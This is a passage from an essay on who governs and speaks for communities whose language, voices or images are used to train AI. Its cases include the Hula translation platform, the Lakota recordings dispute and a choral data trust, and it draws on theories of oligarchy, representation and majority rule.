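That lead's licence forbids any pharmaceutical use of the photographs and states that members do not wish to be "altered or changed". The organisation had refused similar requests for years, so the clause reflected more than the lead's own opinion. But a member who would welcome a medical treatment could have challenged the clause only if they knew that someone was filling in the worksheet.

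Whether members consent can also depend on who can see their answer. One organisation usually asks members in large WhatsApp groups whether it may share their data for job or training opportunities. Its lead described this as a sign of openness and trust, and members appeared comfortable with it. Still, anyone who refuses must do so in front of the people who arrange the opportunities.

All this evidence comes from one informant per organisation, each in charge of the data project. Choksi and colleagues did not interview anyone on probation or the conference committee, which might say that it built its own website because the old system did not work. Nearly everything about family standing and committee seats comes from a single interview. The study shows that informal power can exist alongside majority rule, but not how common this is.

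### The Hula platform

Hula is an Austronesian language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea's Central Province. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation platform that Hula speakers started and run. It grew out of a WhatsApp community with separate groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. Members of the language group had been discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up, which would require a large set of translated sentences. A member with a technical background built the site with AI coding assistants, and the project has spent less than $20 on technology.

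One administrator loads English sentences into the platform. The 77 translators translate them into Hula, and four reviewers check the translations for clarity, cultural appropriateness and consistency, and return doubtful ones with comments. The administrator then exports the approved sentences. The group has produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs and plans to train a translation model on them, followed by a speech recogniser.

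The four reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp language group. This was a sensible choice, since the translators already knew them, but it gave the people who run a chat group the power to decide what counts as good Hula. The reviewers, translators and administrator together make up less than 1% of Hula speakers, and there is one reviewer for every 2,500 speakers.

Members who have moved to cities may use Hula less but have more to spend, and they each give between 10 and 100 kina to a fund that pays village translators 0.10 kina a sentence. At that rate the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, so a dozen donors giving the top amount could pay for all of it. Olewale and colleagues think the donations strengthen collective ownership because they give city members a way to take part. They do not suggest that donors have tried to influence the work, but donors could stop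 paying, and the translators have no comparable leverage over the donors.

Elders lead the review, but translators have to type, which discourages fluent older speakers who seldom write Hula. The platform accepts voice recordings alongside the text, and its builders plan to let people contribute by voice alone and have someone else transcribe. Until then, some of the most fluent speakers will have less effect on the training data than younger people who type easily.

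Reviewers can also favour one way of speaking over another. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) uses Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, to argue that community evaluation may favour recognised experts, dominant varieties and people with better access to technology. Suppose a reviewer who speaks the prestige dialect marks a village word as a mistake. The model then learns the prestige word from the approved sentence, and children who use the model may come to think their grandparents speak incorrectly. Chang's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Olewale and colleagues report no such dispute among Hula speakers, though some translators wanted to enter alternative translations of the same sentence. Reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt. Olewale and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers and translators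 agree about quality, but people who disagree may also never have joined.

### What the five levels measure

Olewale and colleagues place their project at the top of a five-level scale of community involvement.

| Level | Who controls the project |
|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders run the project and consult the community |
| 2 | Community members supply data or feedback, but outsiders plan and control the work |
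| 3 | Community members lead the daily work on a project that outsiders designed |
| 4 | Outsiders start the project, but the community's priorities substantially reshape it |
| 5 | The community starts, designs and runs the project and governs the data |

The level depends on who started the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who owns and controls the data. Each answer can be outsiders, the community or both. The Hula platform scores "community" on all four. A project on Khinalug, another small language, scores "outsiders" on all four and is at level 2.

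The scale is useful because researchers call very different projects "community-based", including some that only consult people. But it treats the community as a single party. A project would reach level 5 whether one chief made every decision or all 10,000 speakers voted. A project could even become less equal as it rose on the scale, for example if a university that had insisted on open meetings handed full control to four administrators who then stopped holding them. A high score shows that outsiders are not in charge, which is a real achievement for a small language, but it does not measure how members share power.

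### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that power ends up with a few people in every large organisation, however equal its members are at first. This is known as the iron law of oligarchy. *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970) reprints much of the argument from his 1911 book on political parties and trade unions.

Early labour organisations tried hard to control their leaders. Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect the head of a league, and their negotiators had to carry a written mandate signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that everyone would learn bookkeeping and be able to take over. Many early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

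These methods fell out of use as the work became harder. Negotiation, law and public speaking take skill, so members began to choose people who had it. Those people improved with practice, while members with full-time jobs elsewhere fell further behind. Committees began to decide the important questions. Eventually the leaders could silence critics by threatening to resign, since nobody else knew how to do the job. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after disagreeing with ordinary members about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels concluded that leaders get their power mainly from being indispensable.

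Influence can become unequal without anyone being greedy. Three project leads learned about licensing because their organisations needed someone who understood it, and the Hula platform has one administrator because one person could build it. But Michels's evidence is a collection of examples, some of which rely on generalisations about the obedience of Germans. His law also has exceptions, such as the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that was still notably democratic in the 1950s.

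In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested Michels's iron law of oligarchy on wikis, websites that volunteers write together. They took the largest 1% of the wikis hosted by the company Wikia, removed those with faulty records, and analysed every edit made to the remaining 683 up to April 2010. Oligarchy should be less likely on wikis, because anyone can join and appointing another administrator requires no extra resources.

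The researchers found that, holding other factors constant, a wiki with 2.7 times as many contributors had 19% lower odds of adding an administrator in a given week. On Seattle Wiki, for example, the number of contributors kept rising until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005. As wikis grew, administrators also did more of the editing on policy pages and undid more of experienced contributors' work.

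These last two effects are small. The coefficients are 0.025 and 0.045, with both quantities on logarithmic scales, so doubling the number of accounts goes with about 2% more policy edits by administrators and 3% more reversals. Shaw and Hill describe the effects as increases of 3% and 5% for every 1% growth in accounts, which is much more than the coefficients imply, but their remark that the changes amount to fractions of an edit per week fits the smaller figures. The study is therefore good evidence that early members keep the top positions. It is weaker evidence that they turn against everyone else, because the effects are small and an administrator who undoes an edit may be right to do so.

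Shaw and Hill found that some wikis stayed more democratic than others, but could not explain why. In an earlier study, Konieczny found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy on Wikipedia. Contributors to a wiki can also leave easily, so they may care less about who runs it. Leaving is harder for Hula speakers who dislike a reviewer, because they cannot change their first language.

### Votes in proportion to wealth

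Some blockchain projects give wealthier members more votes by design. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and people who govern a project built on one often vote with tokens they can buy and sell. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Bittensor, a network for distributed AI training, uses token-weighted voting to govern its subnetworks and distribute rewards.

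Allen and colleagues call token-weighted voting "inherently plutocratic". The argument for it is that people with more invested in a system have more to lose. This resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to give people power in proportion to their stake, but token-weighted voting measures stake by money. A speaker whose voice is in the training data may own no tokens and so have no vote, even if an investor who has never heard the language owns thousands.

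Quadratic voting reduces large token holders' advantage by making votes proportional to the square root of a person's tokens. Suppose an investor holds 10,000 tokens and 99 members hold 25 each. With one vote per token, the investor wins by 10,000 to 2,475. With quadratic voting, the investor has 100 votes and the members have 5 each, so the members win by 495 to 100.

However, the investor can get around this by opening more accounts. Spreading T tokens evenly over n accounts gives n × √(T/n) = √(nT) votes, so with 100 accounts the investor would have 1,000 votes and win. Quadratic voting therefore works only if somebody can check that each account belongs to a different person, and Allen and colleagues describe the existing checks as imperfect. A community with a reliable membership list can check this more easily, but it could also just give each member one vote.

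Another variant, conviction voting, gives people more power the longer they hold their tokens. This discourages investors from buying in for a single vote, but it also formally favors long-standing members. Members can instead delegate their votes, which raises participation but tends to concentrate power among people who are already prominent. Low turnout and vote buying concentrate it further. Allen and colleagues also expect a technical minority to make the decisions about AI models under any voting rule, because the subject is difficult. The blockchain projects they describe have so far voted mostly on network settings and seldom on what a model should learn.

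### How much elites take

Elite capture occurs when a group's better-placed members control its decisions or benefits. Fear of it is a common reason outsiders bypass local leaders, so it matters how much those leaders actually take. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) measured this in 400 Indonesian villages, where the government was expanding a cash programme for very poor families.

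In half the villages, officials chose the recipients as usual, by estimating each household's poverty from its possessions and other characteristics. In the other half, a meeting ranked the households by poverty. The researchers randomly varied who could attend these meetings. In some villages the local head invited five to eight leaders, and in others everyone could attend, which raised attendance from 15% of households to 59%. If leaders were diverting the money, their own families should have done better when only leaders were invited. The researchers found no sign of this, as leaders and their relatives were no more likely than equally poor neighbours to receive the cash under any of the methods.

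Leaders with official posts did gain from three older programmes. They and their relatives were 3 to 8 percentage points more likely to receive benefits than other households at the same level of consumption. Informal village leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were about 6 points less likely.

Even this capture did little harm. Official leaders and their relatives made up at most 15% of the population and were only 9% richer than everyone else. In the programme with the largest bias, capture raised leaders' chance of receiving benefits by 8 percentage points from an average of 42%. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.08/0.42 and by 0.09 gives about 0.003, so the average recipient was only about 0.3% richer with capture than without it. In a fuller calculation, Alatas and colleagues found that ending capture would increase the programmes' welfare gains by about half a percentage point, while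 identifying poor households more accurately would achieve more than 20 times as much. They therefore suggest training local leaders instead of excluding them.

This is strong evidence against assuming that local leaders ruin everything they manage. It applies best to the payments from an AI licence, which a community can divide among its members much as a government distributes cash. If relatives of committee members receive slightly more than their share, most of the money still reaches everyone else.

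Granting the licence is different because nobody can divide up that decision. If four people approve a bad licence, the model affects every speaker, and the community may be unable to get its recordings back. The Indonesian leaders also worked under central government rules, and the conclusion Alatas and colleagues draw is for that level of oversight. A language organisation negotiating with a company may have no oversight.

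In the working-paper version of the study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) found that official leaders gained their advantage when benefits were handed out, not when the list of recipients was drawn up. This suggests that a community should supervise whoever pays out the money at least as carefully as it supervises its vote.

### The case for experienced leaders

Some members have more influence because they are better at the work. Michels himself thought that long-serving leaders understood cause and effect in politics better than newcomers. If a language organisation chose a new negotiator by lot every month, it would keep sending beginners to meet the company's lawyers.

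Experienced members also retain knowledge that nobody has written into the rules. At the Kenyan organisation, an outside contractor once bypassed the usual channels and contacted families about children's data, which confused parents. The organisation responded by training all its members in the relevant rights and laws. The American organisation's ban on pharmaceutical uses likewise came from years of dealing with such requests, and a newcomer writing the licence might not have thought of it.

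This is a good argument for letting experienced people do the work, but a weaker one for letting them choose its purpose. An elder may know better than anyone whether a Hula sentence is correct. But whether to sell the sentences to a company depends on what Hula speakers want, and fluency gives the elder no special knowledge of that. Shaw and Hill accept that an entrenched elite may be harmless if it represents the other members' interests. But those members can check this only if they understand the work well enough to judge it, and often only the long-serving leaders do.

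The Italian farm workers responded by teaching everyone bookkeeping. A community that governs training data can similarly teach more members to read a licence and give more than one of them access to the database. The Hula platform already records who changed what and when. Adding a second administrator who could export the data would make the project less dependent on one person, at almost no cost.

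## Who may speak for the community

Suppose the members of a language organisation elect a chair to run its evening classes. A company asks the chair for a licence to train a speech model on the organisation's archive, and the chair signs. The election was genuine, but members chose the chair to run classes, and nobody asked them about the archive. They can elect a different chair next year, but by then the company will have copied the recordings and trained its model.

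A spokesperson is a person or body that speaks or signs for a community, whether or not the community appointed it. It helps to ask separately who authorised the spokesperson, what the mandate covers, and how members can correct or remove the spokesperson. The members authorised this chair, but not to license the archive, and their power to remove the chair comes too late. An unelected campaigner could do better in some respects, for instance by publishing every proposal in advance and dropping those that members dislike.

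### Authorisation and accountability

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined what makes someone a representative in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In one tradition, which Pitkin traces to Thomas Hobbes, authorisation is enough, because once people have authorised someone, that person's acts count as their own. Pitkin objects that nobody could then represent people badly, since every act within the limits of the authority would count equally. On a rival view, a representative is someone who must answer to the represented afterwards. But representatives who know they will be judged later still need some other basis for deciding how to act, such as when a community's chair must choose the terms of a licence that members will review next year.

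Pitkin herself argues that representatives should act in the interests of the people they represent and be responsive to them. They may use their own judgement, but must explain why when they go against people's wishes. A negotiator could therefore accept a lower fee in exchange for a ban on voice cloning without polling members on each clause, but would have to justify the choice to those who wanted the money.

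Holding representatives to account after they act protects people less well in AI training than in a parliament, where a new majority can repeal a tax. A community's new chair cannot retrieve an archive that a company has copied, and a company that deletes its copy may keep the model it trained. Requiring a members' meeting to approve each licence before it takes effect therefore protects members better than the right to dismiss the chair. The organisation should also tell companies about this rule, because under English and American law it may have to honour what an officer signs if it led the company reasonably to believe that the officer had authority. Even then, the officer can license only the rights the organisation holds, and the speakers may have kept rights of their own.

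### When shared experience matters

Many people would rather have a spokesperson who resembles them. Jane Mansbridge defended this preference, with conditions, in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She argued that shared experience helps most when mistrust makes communication with outsiders difficult, or when a group's interests on an issue are not yet well formed. Such a spokesperson can also help show that members of a group once treated as unfit to govern can govern, and give the group more confidence in the institution.

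One of Mansbridge's examples is Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993. The Senate was considering whether to renew a design patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag, and she persuaded it not to. The patent had not been an election issue, so no senator had instructions from voters about it, and most had apparently not seen why it mattered.

Decisions about AI training often involve subjects on which few communities have a settled view, such as synthetic voices or generated photographs. A person with dwarfism may also notice something demeaning in an image that a colleague of average height overlooks, so a developer who consults only professionals working with the community could miss it.

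Mansbridge also warned that choosing people by a shared characteristic can suggest that everyone who has it thinks alike, and that members may watch "one of their own" less closely. Membership alone does not authorise anyone to sign for the community. A young city resident who speaks a minority language may judge a speech model's accent very well but have no authority to license the village archive.

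### Spokespersons whom nobody appointed

Only a small part of what spokespersons do involves elections. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that someone makes and an audience accepts or rejects. People can make this claim about others as well as about themselves. When a company announces that it has "worked with the Deaf community" and names three consultants, it is claiming to its customers, and perhaps to a regulator, that these three people represent a much larger group.

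This describes how spokespersons acquire influence better than a theory limited to elections does. It also shows why the audience's approval is not enough. The company can accept its own consultants as representative even if Deaf people have not. Saward looks for acceptance by the people the claim is about, when they are free to reject it. That is hard to establish when most of them have never heard of the consultants, since their silence could mean approval, indifference or ignorance.

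In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asks when anyone should speak for others at all. She describes Anne Cameron, a white Canadian writer who had published first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books made it harder for Native authors to be heard. Cameron agreed. The complaint would have applied even if her accounts were accurate, because who is speaking affects how an audience takes the words, and a speaker with easier access to publishers can crowd out others even while supporting them.

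Alcoff rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because some people cannot safely speak and a privileged person who stays silent may just be avoiding criticism. She asks people who want to speak for others to examine their motives, how their own position affects what they say, whether they will answer for it, and what effects their words are likely to have. The last question is the most useful for AI training. For example, an advocate might tell a developer that "our members are comfortable with this," meaning only to share an impression, and the developer might record it as permission.

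Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about informal political representatives, people whom an audience treats as spokespersons although no formal procedure selected them. Booker T. Washington is a historical example. Around 1900, white politicians and donors took his views to be those of Black Southerners, who had not elected him, and this gave him real power over what Black Southerners could obtain. W. E. B. Du Bois criticised both Washington's programme and the way outsiders had elevated him.

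Some of these representatives never wanted the role or do not know they have it. A blind programmer who answers a developer's question about screen readers may later find the answer in a report under the heading "the views of blind users". Salkin argues that informal representatives still have duties to the people they represent, because they have real influence regardless of how they got it. They should consult those people where they can, be open about what they have said, and tolerate criticism from them. Once the programmer learns of the report, they should at least tell the developer that other blind users may disagree.

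Most of the burden of checking should fall on the developer, which created the role, knows how it will use the answer, and usually has more time and money to ask others. Leaving that burden to the programmer would be unfair, since the programmer only answered a question.

### How developers choose their contacts

Older evidence suggests that developers seldom made such checks. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers describing participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of their authors. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 47, they relied on assumptions about people's backgrounds and recruited whoever was convenient or volunteered. Only six projects built relationships with community groups and let those relationships help determine who took part. None asked participants early on to discuss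 how the participation itself should work.

Many projects used a proxy, someone or something that stands in for the people affected. Teachers played the part of children in a robotics project, and actors played patients in the design of a health counselling bot. One interviewee's technology company recruited its own employees from the relevant demographic groups, while recognising that they may be unusual members of those groups because of where they work. Proxies can catch obvious mistakes, but a teacher who knows what children do in class knows only part of what the children would say about the robot.

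Other projects put a specialist in user research between the participants and the engineers. The specialist decided whom to invite and what to pass on. One researcher on the algorithmic side told Delgado and colleagues that the user research specialists talked to participants a great deal, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". If the specialist left out an objection, the engineers and the participants were both unlikely to find out.

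A third kind of proxy is a model trained on people's preferences, which then votes in their place. This saves volunteers from making a hundred decisions a day, but people's preferences change. In one project on allocating resources, participants first favoured places near themselves, but after comparing many pairs of cases, some started to give weight to poverty and income instead. A model trained on their early answers would have kept voting for views they no longer held. They could have corrected it only if the project team had agreed to retrain it, which makes this kind of proxy about as hard to remove as any.

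In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers choose their contacts by analysing recruitment in 37 AI projects and interviewing five researchers. In the projects, researchers usually started the recruitment, most often by approaching an organisation, though many papers did not record the details. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One said a colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits and got no collaborations. Another recommended approaching a non-profit's director of advocacy or programming, because an organisation with such a post is more likely to have time for a project.

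This is reasonable advice for finding a partner, but following it also means choosing spokespersons by their ability to answer emails. An association with paid staff ends up speaking for a community whose other members meet in a church hall, and one successful project gives it a reputation that brings in the next. One interviewee described how a single partnership opened up relationships with many local groups, but often made cold calls to get beyond existing contacts, since staying close to home means "talking to the same people with the same interests".

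Kim and colleagues chose their 37 projects to cover a wide range of methods, so the counts do not show how common each method is. They found their interviewees through their own networks, as they acknowledge, and did not interview any community groups. Their proposal to document recruitment would still help. If a developer records whom it approached, who declined and whom it left out, members can see how someone came to speak for them.

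Even a well-documented approach to an organisation reaches only the people the organisation allows it to reach. In the dwarfism organisation described earlier, a long-standing family or the conference committee might influence the reply more than the elected board does.

### Autistic adults and parents' organisations

A developer that wants advice about autism will find several organisations offering it. The grandparents of an autistic child founded Autism Speaks, a large American charity, in 2005. Autistic people founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network in 2006, and objected that Autism Speaks claimed to speak for autism but had no autistic people in its leadership. Autism Speaks appointed two autistic board members in 2015. In 2019 a group of mostly parents founded the National Council on Severe Autism, arguing that articulate self-advocates do not represent people who have little or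 no speech and need constant care.

Recruiting annotators through a parents' organisation rather than an organisation of autistic self-advocates could change what a model learns. For example, applied behaviour analysis is a therapy that uses rewards to change behaviour. Many parents seek it for their autistic children, but many autistic adults who went through it say it harmed them. If a developer recruited annotators only through a parents' organisation, the reward model would probably learn to favour answers that recommend the therapy. If it recruited only self-advocates, parents might get answers that dismiss what they are asking for.

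Parents have a strong claim to speak about raising and caring for a child, and they know individual children whom no national body has met. But a parent's interests can differ from the child's, for example over whether a therapy should make the child easier to manage. Most autistic adults have also given no parents' organisation authority over how a model describes them. Self-advocates have direct experience that parents lack, though someone who writes policy papers may know little about living in residential care. Since the objections to both groups are partly right, neither deserves an exclusive contract to represent autistic people.

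Rival organisations may also exaggerate how far their constituencies disagree. Lorcan Kenny and colleagues surveyed 3,470 people in the UK for *Which terms should be used to describe autism?* (2016). Large shares of autistic adults and parents endorsed the word "autistic". Professionals were considerably less likely to endorse it, and almost half of them endorsed "person with autism". If a developer had relied on professionals as a neutral party between parents and autistic adults on this question, it would have consulted the group that differed most from both.

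A developer could ask each group about the matters it knows best, keep the results separate, and publish the remaining disagreements. To consult people who do not use speech, the developer would need help from those who understand how each person communicates. A randomly selected panel could add people who belong to no organisation, although its members would have no mandate to sign for anyone else.

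### The Lakota recordings

The dispute between the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and the Lakota Language Consortium concerns recordings and teaching materials. Both sides include tribal members, and both say they are protecting the language. The dispute is not about AI training as such, but a developer of speech technology could face the same disagreement.

Two non-Native people, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded the consortium, a non-profit that produces dictionaries, textbooks and apps. *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024) reports that Ullrich began working in 2005 with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder on the Standing Rock reservation, which straddles North and South Dakota. The tribe at first saw the work as a way to revive the language. But the consortium registered the copyrights only in its own name. *Speaking Authorship*, a note in the Cardozo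 Law Review, explains that tribal members then needed the consortium's permission to use the materials, even recordings of their own relatives.

After Delores Taken Alive died, her grandson Ray, a Lakota teacher, asked in 2020 for recordings of her voice. Ray told Schafer that Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. Ray began making his own lessons with local elders and posting them on Facebook, and received a copyright infringement notice. Nobody can copyright a language, but the law protects recordings and books made from it. The consortium did not respond to Schafer's requests for comment, so this account of the exchanges is Ray's.

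In May 2022 the tribal council voted unanimously to banish the consortium and its two founders from the reservation. The following March, the consortium's leaders complained to South Dakota's education authorities that Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, were running a campaign to defame them. Nine tribes wrote letters supporting the couple, who kept their teaching licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, whose members also speak Lakota, did not write one. It had previously supported the consortium, which works with three schools on the tribe's reservation.

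The Standing Rock council resolved on 10 October 2024 to sue for recordings of the tribe's citizens and for works derived from them. The case is in the tribe's own court and consists of six claims for breach of contract and one under the tribe's Cultural Resource Code of 2015. The code declares that cultural resources found on tribal lands "are the property of the tribe" and restricts their sale on the reservation. Under the code, these resources may include intangible ones that represent the tribe's language and oral history. The tribe reads the code as covering an elder's recorded stories even if the elder agreed to the recording.

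The Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 15 May, argues that the contract claims are more than six years old and therefore too late. It quotes the tribe's answer that time limits do not apply to a sovereign's claims unless a statute expressly says so. The consortium replies that a government enforcing a contract acts as a private party. It also argues that the code cannot apply to anything that happened before 2015.

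The consortium's remaining argument is that the tribal government had no part in speakers' private transactions and should not have had one. Individual speakers agreed to the recordings and signed releases, ten of which the tribe attached to its complaint. The motion quotes one from 2007, which gives "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use and publish recordings of the speaker in all current or future formats. The complaint mentions payments of up to $50 an hour. If the code covered these transactions, the consortium adds, members would need the council's permission to sell a traditional story or dub a film into Lakota. It asks the court to apply the code only to intellectual property that the tribe already owns in some other way, for instance because tribal staff made the recording.

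The motion is the latest known step in the case, with no known ruling. The consortium says that in October 2022 it sent the tribe all 12 recordings at issue, with a permanent, free licence to use them. Such a licence would not give the tribe ownership, though, and the council's 2024 resolution also covers derivative works.

Each side's position creates a problem. If the code protects only recordings that the tribe already owns, declaring them tribal property adds very little. If it covers everything that members create in the language, the council could stop an elder from selling her own memoir. A court or legislature could distinguish between members using their own stories and outsiders acquiring lasting control over a collection, which would leave the elder free to publish and give the council a say over the archive.

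The releases matter for AI because speakers who license their own voices for a speech model in effect decide for speakers who do not. A developer with a release as broad as the one from 2007 might also argue that it covers training, though hardly any speaker could have had that use in mind when signing.

### Two sets of Lakota leaders

People from Standing Rock are on both sides of the case. mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, a post by the consortium's own lawyers, names Sacheen Whitetail-Cross as its executive director and Tipiziwin Tolman as chair of its board. Whitetail-Cross is a Standing Rock citizen who used to manage education for the tribe and started its summer language institute, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Reviving Roots*. Tolman is also from Standing Rock. In 2022, the radio programme Native America Calling discussed the consortium's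 banishment with guests including Tolman, then a board member, and Jennifer Weston, a Standing Rock Sioux co-author of the banishment resolution.

By Mansbridge's standard, then, both sides have spokespersons with relevant experience, but they are authorised differently. Tribal members elect the council, whereas the consortium's authority comes from its board and from the speakers who signed releases. Lakota leadership makes the consortium better placed to understand what speakers want, but it does not make the board a tribal government. The council's election also does not show that it may overrule a speaker about her own voice, which is the question before the court. The council's authority covers only Standing Rock, so it cannot agree or refuse on behalf of Oglala speakers.

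*Speaking Authorship* proposes that Congress presume joint authorship between a tribe and any non-Indigenous author who produces materials documenting or teaching its language. This would give tribes access to the materials and a share of the proceeds, but not a veto, because under US law one joint owner can normally grant a non-exclusive licence without the other's agreement, as long as it shares the profits. A consortium that owned recordings jointly with a tribe could therefore still license them to an AI company. The proposal covers only relations between a tribe and outsiders, and leaves open what happens when a tribe and its own members disagree.

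### A steward for fifteen choirs

The Choral Data Trust Experiment, which ran in the UK in 2024 and 2025, appointed an intermediary from the outset. It grew out of an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst at Serpentine, a London gallery. Fifteen choirs recorded songs that the artists had written for training AI models. The intermediary, a data steward, was to look after the singers' interests in the recordings. A licence set the terms of use, and the singers were surveyed for their views.

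The artists and the gallery settled the purpose of the project, the songs and the idea of a trust before the choirs began to record. Singers could decide whether to take part and could tell the steward what they wanted. The steward dealt with the finished recordings, including how others might use them under the licence. This mandate is narrower than the one the Standing Rock council claims, and it was easier to define because the singers made the recordings for this project and knew that its purpose was AI training.

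With a named steward, a company knows whom to ask, and several hundred singers do not each have to negotiate. But a survey of the singers is only advice unless the steward has promised to follow it. If 60% of singers oppose commercial use and the steward permits it anyway, the singers' protection depends on whether they can enforce the steward's duties or replace the steward. In a trust under English law, trustees must act in the interests of the beneficiaries, who can take them to court, but calling an arrangement a data trust does not by itself create those rights.

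The singers also faced an easier question than Lakota speakers do, because a choir can leave a dataset of specially written songs without losing its repertoire. Other communities can copy the idea of a steward with a defined job, but the singers' willingness to delegate is weak evidence of whether a tribe should hand its language archive to a steward.

### Checking a claimed mandate

Article 18 of the UN declaration discussed earlier gives Indigenous peoples the right to take part in decisions affecting their rights "through representatives chosen by themselves in accordance with their own procedures". An advisory board that a developer has picked does not meet this standard, even if every member is Indigenous. A people may choose its representatives by custom rather than by election.

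Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. It would apply to a ministry that planned to require a national speech model in schools. Its wording does not cover a private company's licence, though the company can adopt the same standard voluntarily. *Speaking Authorship* notes that the US State Department announced support for the declaration in 2011, but that the declaration has not become domestic law.

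Neither article covers a people with two representative institutions. Elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en people in British Columbia signed agreements with the company building the Coastal GasLink pipeline, while hereditary chiefs opposed the pipeline and claimed authority over the territory. A developer who stopped after the councils signed would have missed the chiefs' opposition.

Before relying on a claimed mandate, a developer or a member could ask:

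1. Who chose this spokesperson, and by what procedure? For an Indigenous people, was the procedure its own, as Article 18 requires?
2. Does the mandate mention AI training and this particular material, or did it come from a general election or a contract for something else?
3. Which decisions still need approval from the members, or from the individuals whose voices, images or writing are involved?
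4. If a state is behind the project, has it sought consent through the people's representative institutions before making the decision, as Article 19 requires?
5. Can members stop the spokesperson before anyone copies the data?
6. Who else claims to speak for these people, and has anyone asked them?

A company that wanted to train a speech model on the disputed Lakota recordings would need a new decision from the Standing Rock council and, where possible, new permission from the speakers or their families. The consortium has signed releases from the speakers, but they did not sign on behalf of the tribe. The council is elected and has passed a resolution to recover the recordings, but that resolution does not authorise licensing them for AI. If the company also wanted recordings from Pine Ridge, it would need to seek permission separately from the Oglala.

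## Why a binding decision does not require unanimity

Even after a language organisation has settled its membership and given its negotiator a clear mandate, some speakers may oppose the licence on offer. Requiring unanimity would let a single objector block the licence, but if the organisation can act without full agreement, objectors can ask why they should accept the result. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem for centuries with states and committees in mind, and the main standards on collective consent were written for mines, dams and plantations. Nearly everything in this section therefore applies to AI training by analogy.

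### Founding a group and running it

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke starts from the premise that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. He concludes that each member of a political community must consent to join it, but that the majority may then decide for everyone. He reasons that a community is one body, which can move only one way and must go where "the greater force" carries it. If members could ignore any decision they disliked, joining would have changed nothing. Requiring everyone's consent to each decision would not work either, because illness and business keep some people away from any assembly, and those who attend have different opinions and interests. Locke adds that the founders may expressly agree to require more than a majority.

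Locke's argument is a good one for having some rule that binds members who disagree, but, as the blog post *John Locke's Argument for Majority Rule* points out, it does not single out majority rule. A council of elders or a two-thirds vote would also move the body one way. The post suggests that Locke relied on an unstated assumption that people who regard each other as equals tend to fall back on a simple majority.

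Jean-Jacques Rousseau requires unanimity for the founding agreement. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he asks what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He argues that majority voting is a convention, so it "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least". In a later chapter, *Voting*, he adds that people who reject the founding agreement do not invalidate it but stay outside it, as "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, he counts living there as consent.

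Both arguments fit a choir or a writers' association better than a language community. A singer who joins a choir agrees to its rules and can leave. Most speakers learned their language as small children. They can stay out of the organisation that licenses recordings of the language, but a speech model built from those recordings will still imitate the way they talk.

Rousseau also tries to show that outvoted citizens remain free. In his view, a voter judges whether a proposal agrees with the general will, roughly what citizens want for their common good, so those who lose were mistaken about it. This is hard to accept, since a majority can be wrong or selfish, and Rousseau concedes that the argument fails once the majority no longer expresses the general will. His two practical rules are more useful. He says that graver questions should be decided by a vote closer to unanimity, and that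 urgent ones may be decided by a smaller margin. A licence that lets a company keep a language archive permanently is a grave matter, and the company's deadline for signing seldom makes it urgent for the speakers.

### The cost of requiring more votes

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turn Rousseau's first rule into a calculation. They ask how many votes a self-interested member would want a group to require if the member did not yet know which proposals would come up. N is the number of members, and k is the number who must agree.

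The external cost, E(k), is what a member expects to lose from decisions others make against the member's interests. It is highest when any one person can act for the group. If any resident could order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense, for example, each would order too many. E(k) falls as k rises and reaches zero at k = N, where any member can block a decision that harms them.

The decision cost, D(k), is the time and effort needed to reach agreement. When k is small, a member who demands too much is easy to replace. Near unanimity, everyone's consent becomes indispensable, so each member can hold out for a larger share of the benefits, and D(k) rises steeply. The best rule is the value of k that minimizes E(k) + D(k).

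Buchanan and Tullock draw these curves without numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that E(k) = 40(1 − k/N)² and D(k) = 20(k/N)², in whatever units the members use to compare losses.

| Share who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 67% | 4.4 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

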